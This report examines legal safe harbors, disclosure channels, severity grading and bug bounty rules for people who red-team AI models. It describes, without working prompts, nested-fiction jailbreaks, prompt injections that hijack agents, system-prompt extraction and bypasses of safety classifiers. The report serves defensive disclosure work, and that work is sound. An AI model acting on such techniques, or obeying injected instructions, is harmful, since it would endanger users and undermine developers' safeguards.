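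A company that chooses pre-review will still need some kind of appeal, because it will sometimes flag approved accounts by mistake. Appeals don't require pre-review, so a company that can offer only one of them should start with appeals.

### HackerOne's text for AI research

On 20 January, HackerOne (2026) gave its customers the option to adopt a ready-made safe harbor for AI research. Few companies will draft their own if they have that option. The table compares this text, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, with HackerOne's 2022 text for security research, the *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*.

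| | Security text (2022) | AI text (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester does | Accesses a computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction | Accesses or uses an AI system for good-faith testing, evaluation, investigation or correction |
| What she looks for | A security flaw or vulnerability | A potential flaw, vulnerability or "unintended outcome" |
| Whose safety the results should mainly serve | That of the whole class of devices, machines or online services, or of their users | That of the AI system or its users |
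| Further conditions | A good-faith effort to follow the programme's guidelines, while the programme is active | The company owns or controls the system, and the tester reports to it while the programme is active |
| Examples of possible bad faith | None | Withholding findings until paid, needless damage, taking sensitive data, copying the system to build a competing product |

Under both texts, the company treats the research as authorized, promises not to sue the tester or report her, waives conflicting terms, and offers to confirm that her work was authorized if someone else sues her. The main addition is the phrase "unintended outcome", which removes the doubt about whether the student's forged prescription counts. Dropping "solely" also helps, because it allows for mixed motives.

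One way the newer text is less generous is that it requires the results to mainly serve the safety of the system or its users, and plenty of AI research serves other people. Southen's tests were mostly for the benefit of artists, who may never use an image generator. A person whose face appears in a fake nude isn't a user either. HackerOne probably didn't mean to exclude such work, but a company that wanted to avoid honoring its promise could cite the wording.

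The tester must also report her research to the company. Someone who tests a model and finds nothing wrong may not think there is anything to report, and someone who goes straight to a journalist isn't covered. In its own guidance, HackerOne warns companies against tying protection to terms that researchers accept when they submit a report, because doing so leaves the status of their earlier testing in doubt, and the reporting condition creates a similar doubt.

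The limit to systems the company owns or controls is unavoidable, but it will surprise some testers. Suppose a bank builds a customer service chatbot on another company's model. The bank can authorize tests of its chatbot but not of the underlying model, and every prompt a tester sends may go to both. If those prompts break the model developer's usage policy, the bank's promise doesn't bind the developer.

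Adopting the AI safe harbor text doesn't change a programme's list of targets, so a company could display the badge on its page while accepting reports only about its websites. The promise about bypassing protective measures refers to the AI system "in scope", so the badge may do little to protect a tester who jailbreaks that company's chatbot. Testers should read the list of targets before relying on the badge.

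Neither text mentions accounts, so HackerOne's AI text is a legal safe harbor but not a technical one. A tester would have a good argument that a company shouldn't suspend her under terms it has exempted her from, but the company doesn't need those terms if it can close any account without a reason.

It is hard to say how many companies have adopted the AI text. HackerOne's announcement listed Anthropic, General Motors, Uber and others as customers, but named no adopters. A HackerOne press release did name GitLab as an adopter of the 2022 text. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the makers of an automated hacking tool, gives a rough count for that text, finding it on 171 of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher account, or 29%. The underlying data is private, and the audit did not count the AI text. Still, 29% is low for wording that is nearly four years old and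 on by default for new programmes. The AI text has neither advantage, so it is unlikely to have been adopted more widely.

The same audit shows how a programme's other rules can undo its safe harbor. According to pwnkit, 135 of the 590 programmes had paused submissions. Both texts apply while a programme is "active", and it isn't clear whether a paused programme counts. The audit also found that 131 programmes, some of which may also be paused, banned automated tools, and only two explicitly allowed them. The 2022 text requires an effort to follow the programme's guidelines, so a tester who sends thousands of automated prompts could lose her protection because of her method alone.

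Companies gain more than bug reports from adopting these texts. HackerOne suggests that clear authorization may help them distinguish a researcher's access from a data breach that privacy law requires them to report. IBM's own safe harbor (2025) says that security research "shall not be considered a data breach". A privacy regulator might disagree, but the company is still in a better position than if it had authorized nothing. Testers also get some stability, since a company that has switched on the AI text can't switch it off without going through HackerOne's staff.

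### Who decides whether it was good faith

All of these promises depend on the tester acting in good faith, so it matters a lot who decides whether they did. HackerOne advises companies to try to reach agreement with the researcher rather than decide alone, and to look to best practices and standards if the two can't agree. It also says a company should not withdraw its protection retroactively because of a later disagreement. If there is clear evidence of bad faith, HackerOne's view is that the safe harbor never applied.

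This advice is sensible, but no one enforces it. HackerOne doesn't name an arbitrator, and the company may be the only party that finds the evidence clear. Neither of the texts that companies adopt includes the advice.

Anthropic runs its bug bounty on HackerOne but uses its own safe harbor wording. In the policy it posted on 7 May 2026, it reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher is acting in good faith, and the safe harbor clause repeats this with "in our sole determination". But Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow the policy and meet a list of conditions, such as exploiting a vulnerability only as far as needed to prove that it exists. It also judges each report under the policy in force when the researcher submitted it, so later changes don't apply to earlier reports.

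If the researcher qualifies, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over the research or its responsible disclosure. The clause doesn't declare the testing authorized, waive any terms or offer help against third parties. This programme doesn't cover jailbreaks.

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues criticized both Anthropic and Meta for the "sole discretion" wording and called its removal the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. More than two years later Anthropic still uses it, and there is a decent case for doing so. The company can see from its logs what else a suspect's account did, and it may know about an attack that it can't discuss with outsiders. It also has other users to protect, and if it needed a suspect's agreement before acting, the suspect could refuse. Its lawyers might prefer no safe harbor to one whose meaning they would have to argue about in court, and a safe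 harbor with an escape clause is better than none.

On the other side, the company would be judging a case in which it is the injured party, and the findings that most need protection are the ones that embarrass it most. A tester also wants to know before she starts whether she is protected, and she can't if that depends on what the company later thinks of her. American courts often expect a party to use such discretion honestly, so a company that falsely accused a critic of bad faith to punish her might well lose. But she would have to go through a lawsuit to find out, which the safe harbor was meant to prevent.

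The main justification for discretion is the need to act quickly. Companies have no such need when they sue, so the critics have the better argument about lawsuits. A lawsuit takes months, and a judge could decide the question of good faith without the company's help. A company could therefore drop "sole discretion" from its promise not to sue and lose very little. The companies have the better argument about suspending accounts, because they may have to stop something dangerous the same day. It's reasonable for the company to make the first decision there, provided that somebody else can overturn it.

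Removing the phrase would still leave companies some discretion. IBM asks researchers to give it a reasonable time, "as defined by IBM", to fix a problem before they publish. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to tell no one about a vulnerability until it has confirmed in writing that they may. If a company is slow to confirm, a researcher who publishes without waiting can breach its policy even if the company doesn't accuse them of bad faith.

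### Whether a safe harbor gives misusers an excuse

In 2018 the Knight Institute asked Facebook to change its terms so that journalists and researchers could collect data automatically and set up research accounts. Facebook refused after months of consideration, saying that it could not distinguish good-faith from bad-faith uses. An AI company could make the same objection with more reason, because it may see identical prompts from researchers and from people who want to misuse its model. A promise to leave researchers alone would also give those people a motive to pose as researchers.

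The Knight Institute replied with a draft law that bases protection on conduct a court can examine afterwards. Anyone a platform sued would have to show that their project aimed to inform the public and that they used the data only for that purpose, took reasonable steps to protect users' privacy, and did not materially burden the platform. A project that looked honest at first but turned out to be malicious would lose its protection. Platforms could keep their technical barriers and build new ones. Longpre and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI and conclude that a safe harbor need not hinder action against malicious users.

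This reply is convincing when it comes to lawsuits. A forger who claims he was only testing will have to produce the report he sent to the company and explain why he was at the pharmacy. Since he was willing to commit a crime, he probably never worried much about being sued for breach of contract. The company therefore gives up almost no deterrence by promising not to sue people who report what they find and don't use it to commit a crime.

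The reply is weaker for protection from account suspension, because a user may do harm before anyone checks. Suppose a company exempts approved accounts from suspension, and one of them belongs to someone who wants working malware. If a reviewer catches him three weeks after he gets it, he loses his account and his legal protection but still has the malware.

The Knight Institute's proposal largely avoided this problem because it covered public posts, information about ads, and any other data that the Federal Trade Commission decided people could collect without unduly burdening users' privacy. Misuse of that data could hurt people, but the categories excluded the most dangerous material. Longpre and colleagues extended the argument to every output that a usage policy prohibits, and some of those outputs can do serious damage the first time anyone uses them.

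A company checking afterwards whether a tester acted in good faith also has limited evidence. It can read her prompts, but it usually can't see what she did with the answers on her own computer, and good faith depends heavily on that. Someone planning misuse could report one jailbreak to look respectable and keep a better one for himself. If he lives somewhere the company can't sue him and opened the account with a stolen card, the threat of losing in court later won't deter him.

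These weaknesses are mainly reasons not to exempt accounts from suspension in advance. If the company can suspend first and restore on appeal, someone misusing the model gains nothing by appealing, though the appeal wastes some of a reviewer's time. Honest researchers, however, have to wait to get their accounts back. That wait seems acceptable for tests that might produce instructions for a weapon, but far too burdensome for someone checking a chatbot's medical advice in Yoruba.

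How often misusers would try to claim the protection of a safe harbor is an empirical question, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off needs more study. The Knight Institute's draft law would have provided some evidence by requiring platforms with more than 100 million monthly users to report every year on whether the law's safeguards were adequately protecting their users. Neither the model promises of Longpre and colleagues nor HackerOne's AI text includes a similar requirement, so a company can adopt either one without disclosing how many people falsely claimed to be researchers.

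## What happens to a report, from submission to publication?

The student now wants to report that a chatbot explained how to forge a prescription, and she has to choose whom to send the report to. The company should then acknowledge it, reproduce the behavior, rate its severity and attempt a fix. Somebody should warn the other developers whose models share the flaw, and eventually somebody publishes the finding. AI companies are still improvising several of these steps, which software companies have had decades to work out.

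### Choosing a recipient

A researcher who finds a flaw in an AI model may have nobody to report it to. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% offered no disclosure channel. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks, so even a company with a channel may not have planned for reports about its model's output.

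Even a company that wants such reports can make it unclear where to send them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, gives one email address for jailbreaks, and its bounty policy of May 2026 gives another. A web form, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, accepts universal jailbreaks (those that work across many harmful requests) if they concern biological threats. Since the summer of 2026, a separate programme has accepted jailbreaks that get hacking help from one model, Claude Fable 5. A forged prescription involves neither biological threats nor hacking, so the student would have to choose one of the two email addresses or write to both.

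In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say they have needed personal contacts to get their findings to the right teams. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, so he has more contacts than most. He and Barton-Cooper also tried the reporting tools inside Google's products, a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints. Neither has a place to explain how a jailbreak works, and the button produces no acknowledgment.

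Cattell and Ghosh (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, called the reporting of AI harms ad hoc. That description still fits.

### One form for many recipients

FLARE-AI, the single form that can reach many recipients, is meant to fix this. For the study behind it, published in June 2026, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Some of the experts used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had found.

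Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems let people report anonymously, while 9 allow public disclosure and 8 coordinate with other organizations. Their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Recipients said they urgently need to know whether a flaw is already public or about to be, but only Google's system and the one run by CERT, the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon, collect this information.

The form's opening questions about past harm and bad intent sort reports into four types: real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. A hazard here is a flaw that could cause harm without an attacker, such as a chatbot giving worse medical advice in Yoruba.

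If the reporter answers yes to the third opening question, about real or synthetic child sexual abuse material, the report ends there. Child-safety experts had suggested letting the reporter file a second report without prompts or images, so that the developer would at least learn about the problem. Blocking these reports entirely is legally safer but may leave the developer uninformed.

A report must include six fields: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact, and the time. Contact details are optional. Reporters can fill in up to 30 fields.

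FLARE-AI then produces a file in JSON-LD, a structured format that other organizations' software can read and sort. The student can download the file and send it herself, or choose from dozens of recipients. If she tags a model, FLARE-AI adds its developer to the list. Security vulnerabilities also go to CERT, and reports of actual harm go to incident databases. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

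To see how much work this saves, suppose a tester finds that a hidden instruction on a web page makes several companies' AI agents leak a user's files. She wants to tell Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and CERT. (The student's jailbreak wouldn't work as an example, because the three companies' security forms mostly exclude jailbreaks.)

| Form | Required fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 |
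| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 |
| CERT | 13 | 23–29 |
| All four forms | 30–31 | 49–68 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 |

This saves the tester some work, but less than it seems to. CERT can contact the three companies itself, so a tester who isn't in a hurry could fill in only CERT's 13 fields. Six fields also leave out much of what an engineer needs, so somebody will probably have to write back to her. FLARE-AI sends some of its reports by email, which doesn't help if nobody at the company reads that inbox.

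Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws. Longpre and colleagues leave that question, and how FLARE-AI affects the speed of triage, to future research.

### What a usable report contains

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the tester reached it and where she was. "Claude" alone could mean any of several model families, in different modes, on Anthropic's website or inside another company's product. Most forms ask only for the name of the model. A good report from the student would therefore include:

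- the model, version and mode, with the date and time
- the access route (website, app, programming interface or another company's product) and her country
- every prompt and reply in order, plus a session identifier so that the company can find its own logs
- what the model should have done instead
- how many times she tried the jailbreak in a fresh conversation, and how many times it worked
- whom else she has told, and when she plans to publish

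According to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google now prefers short reports that contain only a way to reproduce the bug and the files needed to check it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute advise developers to make jailbreak reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique IDs.

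Reporters of ordinary bugs can leave out the success rate more often than any other item, because a conventional program usually fails the same way each time it gets the same input in the same state. A chatbot generates its words partly by chance, so it may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, even if nobody has changed anything.

Suppose the student's story works one time in ten. An engineer who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing only refusals (0.9 to the fifth power), and may close the report as impossible to reproduce. The engineer would need 29 attempts to get that chance below 5%. If the student reports that the story worked in 4 of 40 fresh conversations, the engineer at least knows to keep trying.

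The company may also have changed the model or a filter since the student's test, and users often can't see which version they are getting. The company might then tell her that the flaw doesn't exist, even though it did when she tested the model.

A reproducible answer can also be wrong. When DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, received a report that its model had revealed its system prompt and internal parameters, it replied that the model had made them up. The chatbot's forgery instructions might be wrong too, and an engineer who knows nothing about pharmacies couldn't tell. Checking a jailbreak properly takes people who understand the subject as well as the model.

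One way to handle disagreements is to agree on the rules of evidence first. The organizers of a red-teaming event at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference wrote down how the model was intended to behave and required participants to submit statistically valid reports about it. An independent panel settled disputes.

### How long companies take to answer

Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days, but gives no deadline for fixing anything.

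Actual response times vary widely. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker control a user's session and impersonate the user. Its attack worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

In October 2025, by contrast, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

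These two cases can't establish a typical response time, and they differ in important ways. CAISI is a government body, and its attack relied partly on conventional security flaws, which are easier to fix. Barton-Cooper was one person sending an email, though a report about chemical weapons surely deserved a human reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore reports because a written record of a known risk could help someone sue them for negligence. That's possible, though they give no example of it happening. Ignoring a report would also do little to avoid a record, since the sender has a dated copy. Understaffing seems at least as likely an explanation, and the number of reports companies receive has been growing quickly.

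### The flood of AI-written reports

AI has made writing a bug report almost effortless, so people lose little by sending one that is wrong. *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) cites figures from a talk about running Microsoft's queue of bug reports. Submissions have risen tenfold, to around 10,000 a month, and an engineer needs at least an hour to confirm that a reported problem doesn't exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has since fallen to 24%.

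Even at 24%, Microsoft would be spending at least 2,400 hours a month on reports that lead nowhere, which is full-time work for about 15 engineers. The ones that look plausible take the most time, since obvious junk can be closed quickly.

Some programmes have stopped paying for reports or accepting them. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, closed to new submissions at the end of March 2026, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, ended its rewards and now wants proof that the reporter has checked the flaw by hand. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that Google suspended its paid programme for open-source software in October. Google said that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid and promised an update in the first quarter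 of 2027.

These restrictions can also delay real findings. Researchers at the security firm Bynario said Apple's new bounty policy had held up their reports of dozens of vulnerabilities, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026).

AI also finds many real flaws. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne as saying that AI-assisted research had shifted the balance between what people find in open-source software and what its maintainers can fix. A ban on AI-written reports would therefore keep out valid reports as well as false ones.

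Ellis, who helped build the bounty company Bugcrowd, accepts such limits only as a temporary measure. A false report may waste an hour of a company's time, but turning away a true one leaves the flaw in place, and the next person to find it may not report it. He is right, and asking for evidence seems better than asking who or what wrote the report. Anthropic does roughly this in its bounty programme by requiring a working demonstration and closing false AI-written reports.

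All these figures come from ordinary software, and queues of jailbreak reports may behave differently. A company can rerun a prompt 50 times automatically, so reproducing a jailbreak could take less work than reproducing a software bug. Judging whether the answer is dangerous is harder to automate. Duplicates may also be a bigger problem, because anyone can reword a jailbreak slightly and submit it as new. Security researchers raised this problem with Longpre and colleagues and suggested software that compares the meaning of reports.

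FLARE-AI could make the flood of reports worse, because a tool that lets the student reach dozens of organizations at once will also let someone send them a thousand invented flaws. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse it if it lacks proper access controls.

People who report many flaws at once can reduce the burden on those who receive the reports. When Anthropic uses AI to find flaws in other people's software, it generally has a human researcher confirm each one, labels the AI's findings as such, and tries to agree with a project on a manageable pace before sending it many reports.

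### Rating the severity

Developers have no agreed scale for grading jailbreaks, and they usually grade the reports they receive themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to boast about surviving outside testing, which gives them a reason to grade reports low. Researchers have a reason to grade their own findings high, especially if there is a bounty.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and a grader scores four things:

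- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- **Breadth:** how many different attacks it helps with
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops and the rating is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum rating. The company can't lower this rating but can raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon.

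The scale doesn't cover forged prescriptions, but by the same reasoning the student's jailbreak would probably rate fairly low, since a determined forger can find out elsewhere what a prescription looks like. A technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, so a researcher who publishes a working jailbreak can raise its rating.

A scale like this would have been useful a month earlier. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government learned of the report and imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

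The government took the model off the market over the jailbreak, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) puts it in the least serious category. Every other model Anthropic tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. This is the company's assessment of its own product, and a stricter grader might disagree. But if the comparison with weaker models is right, the jailbreak would rate very low on the draft scale.

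### Fixing or mitigating the flaw

Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests from ordinary users during routine coding. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

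Google has said that one reason not to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks is that they are hard to fix, requiring "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. The Fable 5 case gives them some support, since Anthropic dealt with a specific technique in under three weeks. But it did so with its newest model offline and the government watching, and few reports will get that much attention. The two sides may also mean different things by a fix. Blocking a known technique can be quick, but making the model resist untried techniques is a research problem.

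Chance complicates checking a fix, just as it complicates reproducing the flaw. If the company runs the student's old prompt 100 times and gets 100 refusals, it can be 95% confident only that the prompt works less than about 3% of the time. It also learns little about whether the same trick would work in a different story. The company should test variations before it tells her that the flaw is gone, and she should try a few of her own.

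### Flaws that several developers share

The student's trick also worked on a rival's chatbot. Anthropic asks people in this position to report separately to each affected company, and says it will never try to stop them. Some bounty programmes have confidentiality agreements that make it less clear whether people can do this. Telling every affected company is still a lot to ask of someone who may have tested only two models and doesn't know which others have the problem.

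A coordination center can handle disclosure for the researcher. CERT has done this for software flaws since 1988. It takes in a report, works out which companies the flaw affects, contacts them and gives them time to respond, then publishes a note. It can also issue a CVE number, the standard public label for a vulnerability. It can't force a company to fix a flaw, but it can publish without the company's permission.

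CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) shows how this works for AI. In the first jailbreak, which is similar to the student's method, the user asked the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second one inside it. This worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In the second, the user asked the model how it should *not* answer a question, which worked on seven of the eight.

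CERT notified most of the companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X, which then ran Grok, on 8 April. It published its note on 25 April, 50 days after the first notices but only 17 days after notifying X. Of the seven companies listed in the note, only DeepSeek gave a statement. It said that the reported problem was a traditional jailbreak and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture.

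CERT also wrote that various companies had provided statements and changed their services, which seems to conflict with its own list. A user of one of the eight services couldn't tell from the note whether it was still vulnerable. But the public learned that one simple trick had worked on most of the leading chatbots, and none of the companies could have kept that secret by refusing to answer.

CERT can now also receive reports through FLARE-AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that these reports arrive in the platform CERT uses for other vulnerabilities. CERT's staff and a specialist AI team review them and contact developers if they think it worthwhile. They can also look for the same flaw in products built on the affected model, even if the reporter has never heard of those products' makers.

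Others want a system designed for AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes disclosure centers that send out reports by subscription, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with the name of a Llama model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would check who is submitting, grade every report on one scale, and notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time. It would also publish how long each fix took.

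A clearinghouse would fix the worst problem, which is that competitors have little reason to warn each other. It would also hold one of the world's best collections of working jailbreaks, which would make it a target for attackers. It would need very good security, or it could store only what the companies need for a fix and delete the rest. CERT already has the contacts, so it seems sensible to give it more staff who understand AI before building something new.

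### When to publish

Some researchers give the company a fixed deadline, usually 90 days, and then publish regardless of what has happened. Some companies want researchers to wait for written consent before publishing. Other people publish immediately, often on social media.

The case for immediate publication is that users learn about the risk at once and the company has to act. Researchers with no working reporting channel may also feel they have no alternative. But anyone can copy a published jailbreak and use it immediately, so immediate publication is very dangerous for one that produces weapons instructions. It is much easier to defend for a flaw that attackers can't use, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice in Yoruba, because delay would leave its users uninformed and protect nobody.

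Waiting for consent gives the company time to finish a fix and warn its customers. It also lets the company check the claim, and DeepSeek's reply about the made-up system prompt suggests that such checks have some value to the public. But the company can fail to answer, and Anthropic's consent rule has no time limit. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it follows disclosure timelines that it sets itself and may extend if a patch is unusually complex. It would be fair for Anthropic to offer something similar to people who report flaws to it.

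A fixed deadline is the best default of the three because neither side can delay forever. But a jailbreak may never get a complete fix, so the student may never publish if she has to wait for one. If she publishes everything on day 90, she may be publishing a method that still works.

The student can publish her findings in stages. On day 90 she can say which model had the flaw, how often the jailbreak worked, when she reported it and what the company did. She can hold back the exact prompts until they stop working, and for something like a chemical weapon she should never publish the model's answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar split. Under their plan, confidentiality terms would cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period.

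Other researchers then can't check her claim, and the company can say she is exaggerating. She could reduce this problem by giving the full evidence to CERT or a government testing body, which could confirm the result without releasing the method.

### Whether reporting lets companies bury criticism

Many jailbreakers suspect that bad news sent through a company's reporting channel will never become public. Some bounty contracts do have this effect, because they bar participants from describing even resolved jailbreaks without permission. A company that controls the grading, the timing and the right to publish can keep an embarrassing result private indefinitely, even without malice, by repeatedly putting off the decision.

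This is a good reason not to sign such a contract, but a weak reason not to report the flaw. The student hasn't signed a confidentiality agreement, and emailing the company doesn't create one. Her report gives her a dated record that the company knew about the flaw, which makes any later criticism stronger. She can also send the report to CERT so that the company isn't the only one with a copy.

Companies can choose to be more open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 hacking jailbreaks requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers publish once they have coordinated the timing. They suspect that government pressure was a major reason for this.

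The student should put her planned publication date in the first email. Anthropic asks for any such plans in its disclosure policy, but the policy doesn't protect anyone who makes threats, so she should give the date without attaching demands. She would still need Anthropic's written confirmation to be sure that its safe harbor covers her. Anthropic could solve this by letting researchers publish once it confirms or after 90 days, whichever comes first.

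## Which findings do the developers' own programmes accept and protect?

The large AI developers pay outsiders for security bugs, and most now pay for attacks that take over an AI agent. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay for universal jailbreaks on biological threats, but only if the finder has been accepted into a confidential programme. Probably no developer would pay the student for her forged-prescription jailbreak. Most would still accept a report of it, but several would promise nothing about the testing behind it.

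### Security bugs

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI all run bounties for ordinary security flaws, such as a bug that shows one customer another customer's chats. OpenAI's top reward was $20,000 in July 2024. In November 2026 it raised the maximum to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). It also plans an AI-powered "security sprint" with outside researchers, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026).

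Microsoft promises these testers more than Anthropic or xAI does. Under its *Bounty Program Guidelines*, last updated on 20 November 2026, Microsoft won't sue researchers or notify law enforcement over accidental or good-faith violations of its rules. It treats research within the rules as authorized under federal law and Washington State's computer crime law, and it waives site policies that conflict with those rules. If a report affects another company, Microsoft shares it only after that company commits in writing not to take legal action, and it shares the researcher's name only with their written permission. This helps AI testers because a flaw in Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, may turn out to be a flaw in the OpenAI model behind it.

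Microsoft controls the timing of disclosure. Researchers must keep a flaw confidential until Microsoft has fixed it, and must hold back exploit code for another 30 days. Anyone who sets Microsoft a deadline for the fix, including the usual 90 days, forfeits the bounty, though apparently not the safe harbor.

Anthropic's protection for testers may have weakened in 2026. On 7 May it closed an unpaid disclosure programme on HackerOne and directed reporters to its paid bounty. HackerOne's records list the closed programme as covered by the 2022 security text, which declares research authorized and waives conflicting terms. In the paid bounty's record, the fields for that text and the newer AI text are blank. This doesn't prove that Anthropic rejected the texts, but in its own clause it promises only not to take legal action. Testers may now have a chance of being paid, but they may have lost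 the authorization and the waiver.

xAI's bounty runs through the social network X. xAI lists rewards of $250 to $20,000 and tells participants that they take part at their own risk. The rules that X posted in March 2025, which were still its latest in June 2026, contain no safe harbor. A researcher who publishes before X closes her report also loses her reward.

In July 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities*. It found that Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security issues. Meta therefore pays for some model flaws, such as those that let someone extract training data, but not for harmful answers.

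### Attacks that hijack an agent

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the web pages, emails or files that an AI agent reads for its user. Prompt injections suit a bounty better than jailbreaks do, because the victim is someone other than the person who wrote the prompt.

OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March to pay for reports of abuse and safety risks, even when they don't count as security vulnerabilities. A hijacking qualifies only if an attacker's text makes someone else's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information at least half the time. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward is $7,500, for reporting a severe, consistently reproducible flaw and suggesting clear steps to fix it. The programme follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, with some additions. Tests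 involving other companies' tools must also comply with those companies' terms.

The 50% rule keeps engineers from spending time on flukes, but it is too strict for attacks that can reach many people. An attack that works one time in ten doesn't qualify, yet it would hijack about 100 agents if 1,000 read the web page where the attacker had hidden the text. OpenAI might still accept the report under a catch-all category for other harmful agent behavior if the researcher could show plausible and material harm.

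The same bounty covers ways of evading account suspensions and bans. In principle, a researcher who had lost her account could earn a reward for showing how she got back in, though OpenAI probably wouldn't reward a method as simple as using a second email address.

Google's test is what happens to the victim. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as they stood in March 2025, accepted three kinds of prompt attack:

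- an injection that the victim can't see and that changes her account or anything she keeps in it
- an injection into a tool whose responses feed decisions that directly affect victims
- extraction of a system prompt, if the prompt contains sensitive information

A report that hidden text in an email could make Gemini, Google's model, delete the recipient's calendar would have qualified under Google's programme, but a report that you got Gemini to say something forbidden in your own chat would not.

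In October 2025, Google moved AI flaws into a separate programme. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that it excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, but heise online's *Google* lists hidden injections that change a victim's account among the qualifying flaws. Google most likely excludes injections that affect only what the model writes and accepts those that act on somebody's account. The top base reward is $20,000, which multipliers can raise to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

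Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, revised on 20 October 2026, typically pays nothing for a prompt injection unless it has a security impact on someone besides the attacker. Leaking the system prompt doesn't usually qualify either. Rewards range from $100 to $30,000, but the highest go to conventional bugs such as code injection. The listed maximum for "inference manipulation", the category closest to tampering with a model's responses, is $8,000.

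Anthropic's rules are harder to apply to agents. Its public bounty covers Claude Code, a programming agent that can ask for permission before it runs commands. A bug that lets commands run without permission qualifies, but in May 2026 Anthropic warned that it would probably close many such reports as duplicates while it worked on a broader fix. If hidden text causes the model to misuse a permission it already has, the flaw may instead fall under "model content and responses", which the bounty excludes. It makes sense to ask Anthropic which category applies before starting a long investigation.

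### Universal jailbreaks

Developers have practical reasons not to pay for every jailbreak. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact on users hard to assess. Google also rewards only the first person to report a flaw, and it can't easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. In 2024 OpenAI told researchers that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they are not separate bugs that it can fix directly.

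OpenAI and Anthropic avoid much of this problem by setting the questions in advance. Participants look for a single method that makes the model answer a fixed set of dangerous biological questions. The company then knows what counts as success and doesn't have to argue about whether the answers matter.

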